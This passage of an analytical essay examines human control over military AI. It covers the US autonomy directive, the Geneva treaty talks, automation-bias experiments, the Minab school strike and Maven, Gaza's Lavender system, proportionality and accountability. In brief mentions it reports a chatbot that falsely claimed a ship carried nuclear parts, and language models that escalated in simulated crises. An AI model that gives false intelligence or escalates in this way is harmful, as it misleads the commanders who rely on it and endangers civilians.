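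The answer changes if a second truck has pulled up and the drone can't tell which one the pilot marked. If its software lets it pick one and attack, the drone is selecting the target itself. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. With the link down, the drone can't get that input, so it must break off the attack. A strict reading of meaningful human control would also require this. The brigade then loses the chance to strike and perhaps the drone, and the crew in the orchard can go on launching.

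Some drones already operate close to full autonomy. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked groups of targets on their screens. According to Tan, the drones could then correct their course after losing the signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate by themselves. He also describes Russia's V2U, which can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. CSIS, however, holds that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though the V2U comes closest.

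Hepworth and colleagues test their standard on a fictional case in which a ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital loses its link to the commander. The commander has told it to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7%. The vehicle requests a decision, detects that the message hasn't got through and takes the detour at once, which the commander later approves.

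On a one-hour journey the extra 2% is little more than a minute, and most people would be glad that the vehicle kept going. Hepworth and colleagues count the episode as a success. But the order didn't cover what to do if nobody answered, so the vehicle inferred its authority from the general aim, which would be dangerous in a weapon. An armed drone that reasoned the same way could attack the second truck because its commander would probably have wanted that. Limits give little protection if a machine may relax them whenever it can't reach anyone. An order to a weapon should therefore include instructions for a lost link. If the order has none, breaking off is the safest default.

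### Whether software that directs weapons is a weapon

In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande think the directive should cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The existing definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Software can already combine sensor data and assign targets, and they expect it will soon select and engage targets with no person in the loop. They want testing and accountability to apply where the choice to strike is made, so they would use the same definition for any agent, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one.

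This reaches too far. Bondar and Mande add that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is much wider than their own definition. The directive would apply even to a program that sends ammunition trucks to the right battery. Reviews could also take a lot of time. Maven's developers changed their software in 90-day cycles, and if the Pentagon treated each version as a substantial change, its most senior officials would have to review the same software several times a year, leaving them less attention for the weapons that need it most.

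Tan, who doesn't discuss the CSIS paper, wants a narrower update. He thinks much of the confusion comes from people using different terms interchangeably. He also argues that a weapon's category depends on both what it can do and how a force chooses to use it. Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Nobody could learn from a new definition of autonomy how a unit actually uses the Altius.

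Tan would rather have the Pentagon explain how its present terms apply to hard cases. In one of his examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks 20 minutes after spotting it, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon would have to explain whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of about 314 square kilometres that may also contain tanks nobody selected. Tan also wants the update to say where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps belong.

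Tan concedes that autonomy may come to lie in a network instead of in any one weapon, and this is the strongest objection to this approach. A program might assign targets to 50 drones, each of which attacks only what the program gives it. A reviewer who examined each part separately would find that the drone follows instructions and the program has no warhead, even though no person chose the targets. Clearer examples for single weapons would not help a reviewer catch this.

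The directive's present wording could cover a program that picks targets for drones, if reviewers look at the program and the drones together. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a target that the program picked is not one that an operator selected. The program and its drones would then form one autonomous weapon system. But the directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a developer could use that exclusion to keep the program out of the review. One added sentence could prevent this by making software part of any weapon that it can direct without a person's approval. This is the kind of narrow change Tan prefers, and it would give Bondar and Mande most of what they want. Maven would stay outside the autonomous category as long as a person selects each target.

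### NATO's principles and its study of control

NATO's rules are more general. The alliance adopted six principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the five principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and repeats in the directive, except that NATO lists lawfulness separately. Governability comes closest to human control. It calls for suitable interaction between people and machines and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but none of the six principles requires a person to approve each strike.

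In January 2026 NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a study of meaningful human control. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the research group concluded that control is a property of people, machines and organisations together, not a single feature that a developer can add, and that it needs attention throughout a system's life. The study sets out 17 possible approaches, including technical design, training, and measures to keep operators aware of the situation. It connects them in a "holistic bowtie model", which links people and their machines to organisations, societies and still larger systems.

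This view suits the ship, the list and the drone better than a test of who pressed the button, because people set the captain's speed threshold, the ranking rule and the instructions for a lost link well before the strike. But when control is spread over so many people and stages, it is harder to show that a particular system lacks it, and a commander about to use that system needs a definite answer.

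### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. By August 2026 a group of government experts had drafted elements for possible rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called them a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty.

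In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed negotiations on a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) adds that 163 states voted for a UN resolution on 29 October. He takes the vote as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons.

Members of the conference that ended on 21 November told the experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents.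 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The experts have also moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control", which the ICRC still uses. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group now writes of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with the older term "control". States may find that wording easier to agree to. But if each state decides what the context calls for, the phrase would permit nearly everything that the US directive permits. The new mandate also covers only autonomous weapons, so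 rules based on it would not apply to an officer who clicks through a ranked list, however little time each click takes.

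## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

An officer with the power to reject a target will use it only if something about the target looks wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much, and the Army's training of Patriot crews had encouraged it before 2003. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the software raised no alert. People with the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, prefer their own judgement even when there is evidence that the program is more reliable.

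In the orchard example, an analyst who approves a strike on a farm truck because the screen labels it a launcher makes an error of commission. An analyst who never asks about the farmhouse because no warning appeared makes an error of omission. An analyst who dismisses a correct label because the program mislabelled a tractor as a launcher last week shows algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes as a case of aversion, writing that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. That overstates what Aegis did. It collected accurate data that the crew had to interpret, and they misread it rather than refusing to believe the machine.

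More accurate software can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate software may still be the better choice. Suppose a program labels 1,000 trucks and gets 100 wrong, and alert reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so ten remain. If a better version gets only ten wrong and complacent reviewers catch half, five remain. But the whole gain comes from the software, and the reviewers are a weaker second safeguard for a commander who relies on them.

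Catching mistakes also depends on the conditions people work in. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, take four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, who argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if all four hold:

- Causal power is having the means to intervene, such as a button that removes a target from the list.
- Epistemic access is knowing enough to recognise a risk and deal with it.
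- Self-control is being in charge of one's own actions, which someone exhausted or drunk is not.
- Fitting intentions are the motivation to do the job properly.

Time isn't on the list, but it affects epistemic access, since a recent photograph is useless to an officer who has no time to open it.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experimental test of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at the US Military Academy at West Point. Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In that study, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 participants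 from 2022 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the five easier rounds, they could still see enough to work out the right answer. Each participant gave a first answer, received advice and then kept or changed the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. There were eight combinations, plus a control in which participants received no advice.

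When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) don't overlap. The paper's raw figures are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

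The cadets also knew more about AI and were warier of it. About 14% of them answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 0.28% of the original 9,000 adults. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned toward agreeing.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment they had no connection with whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomised both.

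The evidence for algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for cadets, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But these percentages also seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds. For the figures to measure only rejected correct advice, participants would have had to reject it about nine times out of ten. The count more probably includes rounds in which participants already had the right answer, received matching advice and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

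The comparison on automation bias is sounder but also has problems. The public took the survey three years before the cadets did, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

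On all four conditions, the cadets had an easy job. They could always change their answer, the evidence was on the screen, the survey took about 12 minutes, and a small bonus in course points encouraged them to take part. They also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, as Wilcox and Metcalf recommend for staffs, whereas an officer who opens a ranked list of targets sees the software's answer first. Even so, the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because nobody could change an answer without first receiving advice.

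### Minutes per target

Reviewers need time to catch mistakes, and they have less of it for each target as the number of targets rises. In an illustrative case with invented staffing figures, 20 reviewers each working 12 hours a day without a break would have 14,400 minutes a day between them. At 55 targets a day, the pace GAO recorded for one Army team, each target would get more than four hours of reviewer time. At 1,000 targets a day, each would get 14.4 minutes. At 5,000, which officials told GAO they might reach with more advanced AI, each would get 2.9 minutes.

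| Arrangement | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per target | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Two reviewers per target | 7.2 minutes each | 1.4 minutes each |
| Two minutes for each clear case (90%), the rest for doubtful ones (10%) | 126 minutes per doubtful case | 10.8 minutes per doubtful case |

Requiring two reviewers halves the time each one has, but may still catch more errors. Suppose a single reviewer catches 80% of errors in 14.4 minutes and 65% in 7.2. Two people working independently for 7.2 minutes each would both miss an error about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35), compared with 20% for one reviewer with the full 14.4 minutes. If both look up the same outdated record, however, they will make the same mistake.

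Reviewers who concentrate on doubtful cases have much more time for each one, and a little evidence suggests that people also prefer to work this way. In four small workshops, Faas and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

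The danger is in the sorting. A target record can be complete, consistent and wrong, and it will then go into the two-minute pile.

### The strike on the Minab school

The US and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and strikes hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The death toll is at least 165 in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), and 182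 (168 children and 14 adults) according to Iranian state media.

By 11 March a preliminary US military assessment had found the United States at fault for the strike on the school. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had labelled the school building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command.

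The label was years out of date. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. By 2017, the school appears to have had separate entrances and walls between it and the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst spotted changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

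The missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had chosen, and an accurate weapon can't correct an error in the records used to choose its target. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the UN mission rejected the possibility that an attack on the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident.

In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform that repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school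 strike, report reveals* (2026).

Few people were left whose main job was to prevent such errors. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day would have had 43 seconds for each, compared with about seven minutes for a team of ten. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports, citing a GAO review, that the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had also filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026.

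If these accounts are right, the commanders had causal power, since they could have taken the site off the list. The people who built the strike package lacked epistemic access, because the analyst's remarks never reached them. The commanders who set the alerts aside may not have known about a school, but they knew the information was old and needed checking. They put speed ahead of the check, which looks more like a failure of fitting intentions. There is little public evidence about self-control, such as how tired the staff were.

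The Pentagon appears not to have published the findings of its inquiry as of early December. According to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command submitted them in April, and Central Command then kept them for further examination. His sources said that the military also didn't order the usual last stage of a damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Pentagon had not announced a release date by 23 October.

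### Maven's part in the strike

Nothing published so far shows that AI caused the strike. The building had become a recognisable school by about 2018, when Project Maven was only about a year old, and the label came from an intelligence database. Bloomberg's sources say the site went into the Maven Smart System with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also say some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the software. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, although it isn't clear why. If so, they made an error of omission, a kind the West Point experiment couldn't test.

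Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. His view is compatible with the account of Bloomberg's sources, who described people trusting a recommendation too much rather than software firing by itself.

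Nobody has published how Maven ranked the site, whether a vision model or a language model handled any of the evidence, what users saw on the screen or how long anyone looked at it. The site might also have appeared on a list that staff drew up without Maven. US forces made a very similar mistake without AI in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners relied on outdated maps and databases.

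CNN's sources and Bloomberg's also point to different failures. If commanders saw the alerts and set them aside, they might have done the same with a warning from Maven. Connecting the databases would have helped if the staff who worked in Maven never saw the alerts. Both failures could have happened, involving different people in the same chain of command.

In another incident that Torpey describes, the mistake was more clearly the machine's. A special operations analyst relied on a chatbot, which wrongly claimed that parts for nuclear weapons were on their way to Iran aboard a ship sailing under the Chinese flag. US forces nearly boarded the ship.

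### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

Review times had already become an issue in Gaza, where Israel used two decision-support systems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender searches databases for suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the magazine, the army knew at the time that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

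The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports, though they don't set out the evidence. In a footnote citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the claim about operators having only seconds was probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

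Their explanation doesn't rule out quick approvals. A commander who accepts marks that are right 90% of the time has accepted that one in ten will be wrong, and may see little reason to give reviewers much time. What the reviewers check matters as much as how long they take. Checking that the target is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian with the same name as a fighter. By +972's account, the officers had causal power but almost no epistemic access, while by the army's account they had both. Outsiders would need records of how long reviewers spent and how many targets they rejected to tell which account is closer to the truth.

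### Faster without being less rigorous

Supporters of targeting software often say that it speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. But the study they cite, by Probasco, reports a hundredfold difference in staff numbers, not in time or accuracy.

The claim could still be true. If software collects in one minute what used to take an analyst an hour, the analyst has more time to think, provided the force uses some of the saved time for checking. Bloomberg's sources said that work on target lists in the Iran campaign took minutes instead of hours, but that the pace of the strikes left less time for additional confirmation. Commanders apparently used the saved time to strike more targets.

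Even if targets are checked just as rigorously, the number of mistakes per day also grows with the number of targets. If 1% of approved targets are wrong, a force that strikes 55 a day makes a mistake about every second day. At 1,000 a day, it makes ten mistakes daily. To keep the daily number of mistakes the same, the error rate would have to fall about 18-fold, to 0.055%.

If the target list is fixed, a faster force may get through it sooner with the same total number of mistakes. But the ability to process 1,000 targets a day is also a reason to put more of them on the list, and investigators have less time to find out what went wrong on the first day before the second day's strikes begin.

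### Checks that could catch more

The simplest response to Minab would be to make each target record expire unless someone has recently checked the site. The Pentagon's platform already had alerts for old intelligence, but commanders reportedly bypassed them. A stricter system would lock an expired record until someone attached a recent image and signed for it, and only a named senior officer could override the lock. The checks need not take long. If 300 of 1,000 records had expired and each took ten minutes to check, the total would be 50 hours, or two and a half hours for each of 20 reviewers. The system would have to count from the last time someone looked at the site, because if it counted from the last edit, a corrected spelling would make an old record look new.

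Independent checks help only if the second person uses different evidence. For the Minab site, an ordinary online map would have been enough to raise doubt. A larger civilian-harm team would give someone the job of checking such a map, but the team would also need the authority to hold a target back, because commanders could otherwise ignore the mistakes it found.

Software can do some of this checking. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies. But they may also encourage the belief that Maven will detect anything wrong, which contributed to the problem. Users would need to know which errors the features can't detect and how often they miss the ones they can.

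The only way to know how many errors reviewers miss is to test them. One method is to add false records to a list on purpose, called seeding, and count how many the reviewers find. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%, along with 24 real ones. If real errors are about as hard to find, there were probably about 30, and reviewers missed about six. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 seeded errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

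Seeding a list with deliberate errors may also keep reviewers alert, since Lyell and Coiera found fewer errors of automation bias when the automation's accuracy varied. But it tests reviewers only on the kinds of error that the organisers thought of. In a live list, a missed seed could send a missile to a real place. Seeded records therefore belong in rehearsals, or in a system that removes them before anyone can issue an order.

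The case for slower review is strongest for fixed targets such as buildings, which can't drive away within minutes as a rocket launcher may. US databases had listed the Minab compound for years. If 700 of 1,000 first-day targets were fixed, and the same 20 reviewers had 30 days before the war to check them, each target would get about ten hours. Commanders may object that they need to hit as much as possible in the first hours, while the enemy is unprepared. That is a reason to check fixed targets early and to leave any unchecked ones off the first day's list. The objection is stronger when a war starts at short notice. People may move into a building after the check, so someone would still have to look at a recent image shortly before the strike. At two minutes per target, the 20 reviewers could do this for all 700 in 70 minutes.

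## Which decisions stay with commanders and who answers for them

A reviewer at a screen makes only one of the decisions that lead to a strike. Other people have already decided, sometimes long before, what the force is trying to achieve, how many of its own soldiers it may lose and what it may attack. Software now contributes to all of these decisions.

| Decision | What AI contributes | Who decides | When they decide |
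|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Forecasts and draft options | Governments, then each commander within the limits they set | Before the operation |
| Accepting risk to one's own troops | Estimates of losses under each plan | The commander of those troops | Before the operation and as it changes |
| Setting rules of engagement | Drafts, and checks of plans against the rules | Governments; in NATO, the North Atlantic Council | Before the operation |
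| Judging proportionality | Estimates of damage and civilian deaths | Whoever plans or decides on the attack | During planning and again if the facts change |
| Approving a strike | Identified and ranked targets | A commander or an officer with delegated authority | Just before the strike, or when switching on an autonomous weapon |
| Stopping an attack | Alerts about changes at the target | Anyone with authority over the attack | At the moment of action |
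| Using nuclear weapons | Analysis of warning data | In the United States, the president alone | At the moment of action, using plans made years earlier |

Constitutions and military doctrine leave the choice of war aims to people, though no treaty forbids a government to ask a language model what those aims should be. A model can help by showing that an aim is out of reach, for example that a brigade can't hold a bridge until Friday without more fuel. If the model also proposes the new aim and the commander just signs it, software has taken over part of command.

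A simulator can estimate the risk to a force's own troops, but the commander should decide how much risk to accept to save time. Suppose it predicts 4 casualties for a plan that takes 6 hours and 10 for one that takes 2. A program can rank the plans only if someone specifies how many extra casualties are acceptable to save an hour. If that number is below 1.5, the program picks the slow plan, and if it is above 1.5, the fast one. A staff officer who enters the default value of 2 has therefore chosen the fast plan for the commander, without either of them realising it.

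Rules of engagement set out when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. Software can check a plan against hundreds of pages of these rules. It does well with a rule like "no artillery within 300 metres of a village", but has more trouble with "hostile intent", which depends on what someone is about to do.

The law of war does not require a person to approve each strike, and US policy requires only appropriate human judgement. During the Iran campaign, the US military said that people made the final decisions when it used AI tools, according to Fox News. The statement does not show how much those people knew when they approved strikes.

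### Proportionality and the reasonable commander

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rule. Software can estimate the harm, for example by predicting two deaths in a farmhouse, with a plausible range from none to nine. No formula determines whether that harm is excessive, because deaths and military advantage have no common unit.

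Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have decided. In 2003 the judges who tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. The test is based on what the commander could know at the time, so it protects commanders who make honest mistakes.

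AI raises the standard because it makes more information available. If a program can find out in a minute that a family sleeps in the farmhouse, a commander who doesn't check has a weaker excuse than one without the program. Relying on the program can also be unreasonable. If the estimate of two deaths comes from a picture taken at noon, and children come home from school at three, a reasonable commander with time to spare would get a new picture. Commanders who set aside a warning that their intelligence is old, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike, would have trouble meeting this standard.

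The protocol also obliges people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Software can watch a target without getting tired, and it can reasonably have more freedom to stop an attack than to start one. If it wrongly aborts a strike on a truck, the brigade loses a chance to hit the truck, whereas a wrong attack may kill a farmer. But if a ship is defending itself against missiles, a wrong abort could kill the crew. An enemy who learns what triggers an abort can also imitate it, for example by painting a red cross on a launcher.

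### Nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start and end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments, with no inspections to verify them.

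Human control is easier to keep over "executing" a decision than over "informing" it, because a person can turn a key. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If software had merged the satellite and radar data into one score, an officer in his place might not have seen the disagreement that pointed to the error.

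False alarms are also likely to outnumber real ones by a wide margin. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. About 99% of its alarms would then be false. A president might have ten minutes or less to decide. In Payne's simulated crises, language models tended to escalate under deadlines.

A person can also make the decision long before anyone acts on it. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister decides in peacetime, with days to think, and a submarine commander might carry out the decision years later without being able to ask anyone. A commander who sets limits for an autonomous weapon also decides in advance, but the submarine commander reads the letter and can see whether it fits the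 circumstances.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers do this while the state studies, develops, buys or adopts the weapon. The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but its own policy has required legal reviews since 1974.

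One review of a rifle may last for decades. A vision model's error rate depends on the season, the region and the latest update, so a review of it is only as good as the conditions in which developers tested it. If they tested the model on bare winter fields, reviewers have learned little about how it performs at harvest time, when farm trucks carry long loads. Any update that changes which objects the model labels as targets should lead to a new review.

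It is less clear whether Article 36 covers decision support. A narrow reading would exclude a program that ranks targets because it has no warhead. But the program changes how a force chooses what to attack, which is a good reason to treat it as part of a method of warfare. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely find out which reading a government has adopted.

### One wrongful strike, from developer to commander

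Suppose the truck in the orchard belongs to a farmer. It carries irrigation pipes, and a crop-spraying drone nearby uses the same radio frequency as the enemy's attack drones. The software gives an 89% probability that the truck is a launcher, an analyst confirms it, and the strike kills three people.

The developer had told the army that the model wrongly flags one farm truck in ten, but had never tested it at harvest time. The data owner, the office that keeps the list of enemy radio frequencies, had received a report about the crop sprayer two months earlier but hadn't updated the list. The analyst used only one of the ten minutes available. The commander had ordered the staff to clear the queue by dawn and to accept anything above 85%.

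None of them is likely to be criminally liable. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and the analyst believed the truck was a launcher. Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they should have known about them and did nothing, but here no subordinate committed a crime. Prosecutors could still examine the commander's own conduct, because the protocol requires people to do everything feasible to verify a target, and nine minutes went unused. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough to convict.

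Military discipline has a lower threshold. The army can punish the analyst for neglecting her duty and the commander for setting a rule that could leave up to 15% of approved targets wrong. It can also punish someone in the data office, if it can work out whose job the update was. The developer is harder to hold liable. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about, as this developer did.

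A state owes compensation for violations by its forces, no matter which individual was at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability.

All four parties to the orchard strike could have acted differently, so it doesn't fit well with the best-known argument that AI leaves a gap in accountability. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a machine makes its own choices, neither its programmers nor its commander can fairly be blamed, and nobody can punish the machine. Nor does one person's blame shrink because others share it, so the analyst's nine unused minutes don't excuse the commander's 85% rule.

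The gap in criminal law predates AI. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

AI can make it harder to prove who was at fault. An investigator can ask an analyst why she trusted a label, but may never learn why the model produced it. When a system has several suppliers, each can point to another's part, as Palantir did after Minab. The analyst may then take all the blame because she was the last person to click. An army can prevent much of this by naming one owner for each data set and threshold, and by recording the software version, what was on the screen and how long anyone looked at it. When a failure still occurs that nobody could have foreseen,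 the state should pay compensation and nobody should go to prison, as with an unforeseeable brake failure in an army lorry.

### Whether judgement fades

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, compared action in war to walking in water, where even simple movements become difficult. He called the sum of these difficulties friction. Commanders learn to deal with it through experience, and the best develop what he called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what others would understand only after long study. He wanted peacetime exercises to include friction so that officers could practise their judgement.

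James Johnson, a British scholar of AI and strategy, applies this to Boyd's cycle in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022). In Boyd's account, a commander orients by combining new information with experience, culture and earlier analysis. Much like Wilcox and Metcalf, Johnson argues that AI can't reliably replace people in this step because war is full of new situations. He also argues that confining AI to tactical decisions won't contain its strategic effects.

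Johnson's claim about what AI can't do has weakened because models have improved a great deal since 2022. The argument about practice doesn't depend on that claim. An officer who never compares three conflicting reports won't learn to do it, even if the software does it well, and better software gives her fewer reasons to try.

There is some evidence of deskilling from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months, even though the doctors had used the skill for years. The study had no comparison group and the patients were different, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

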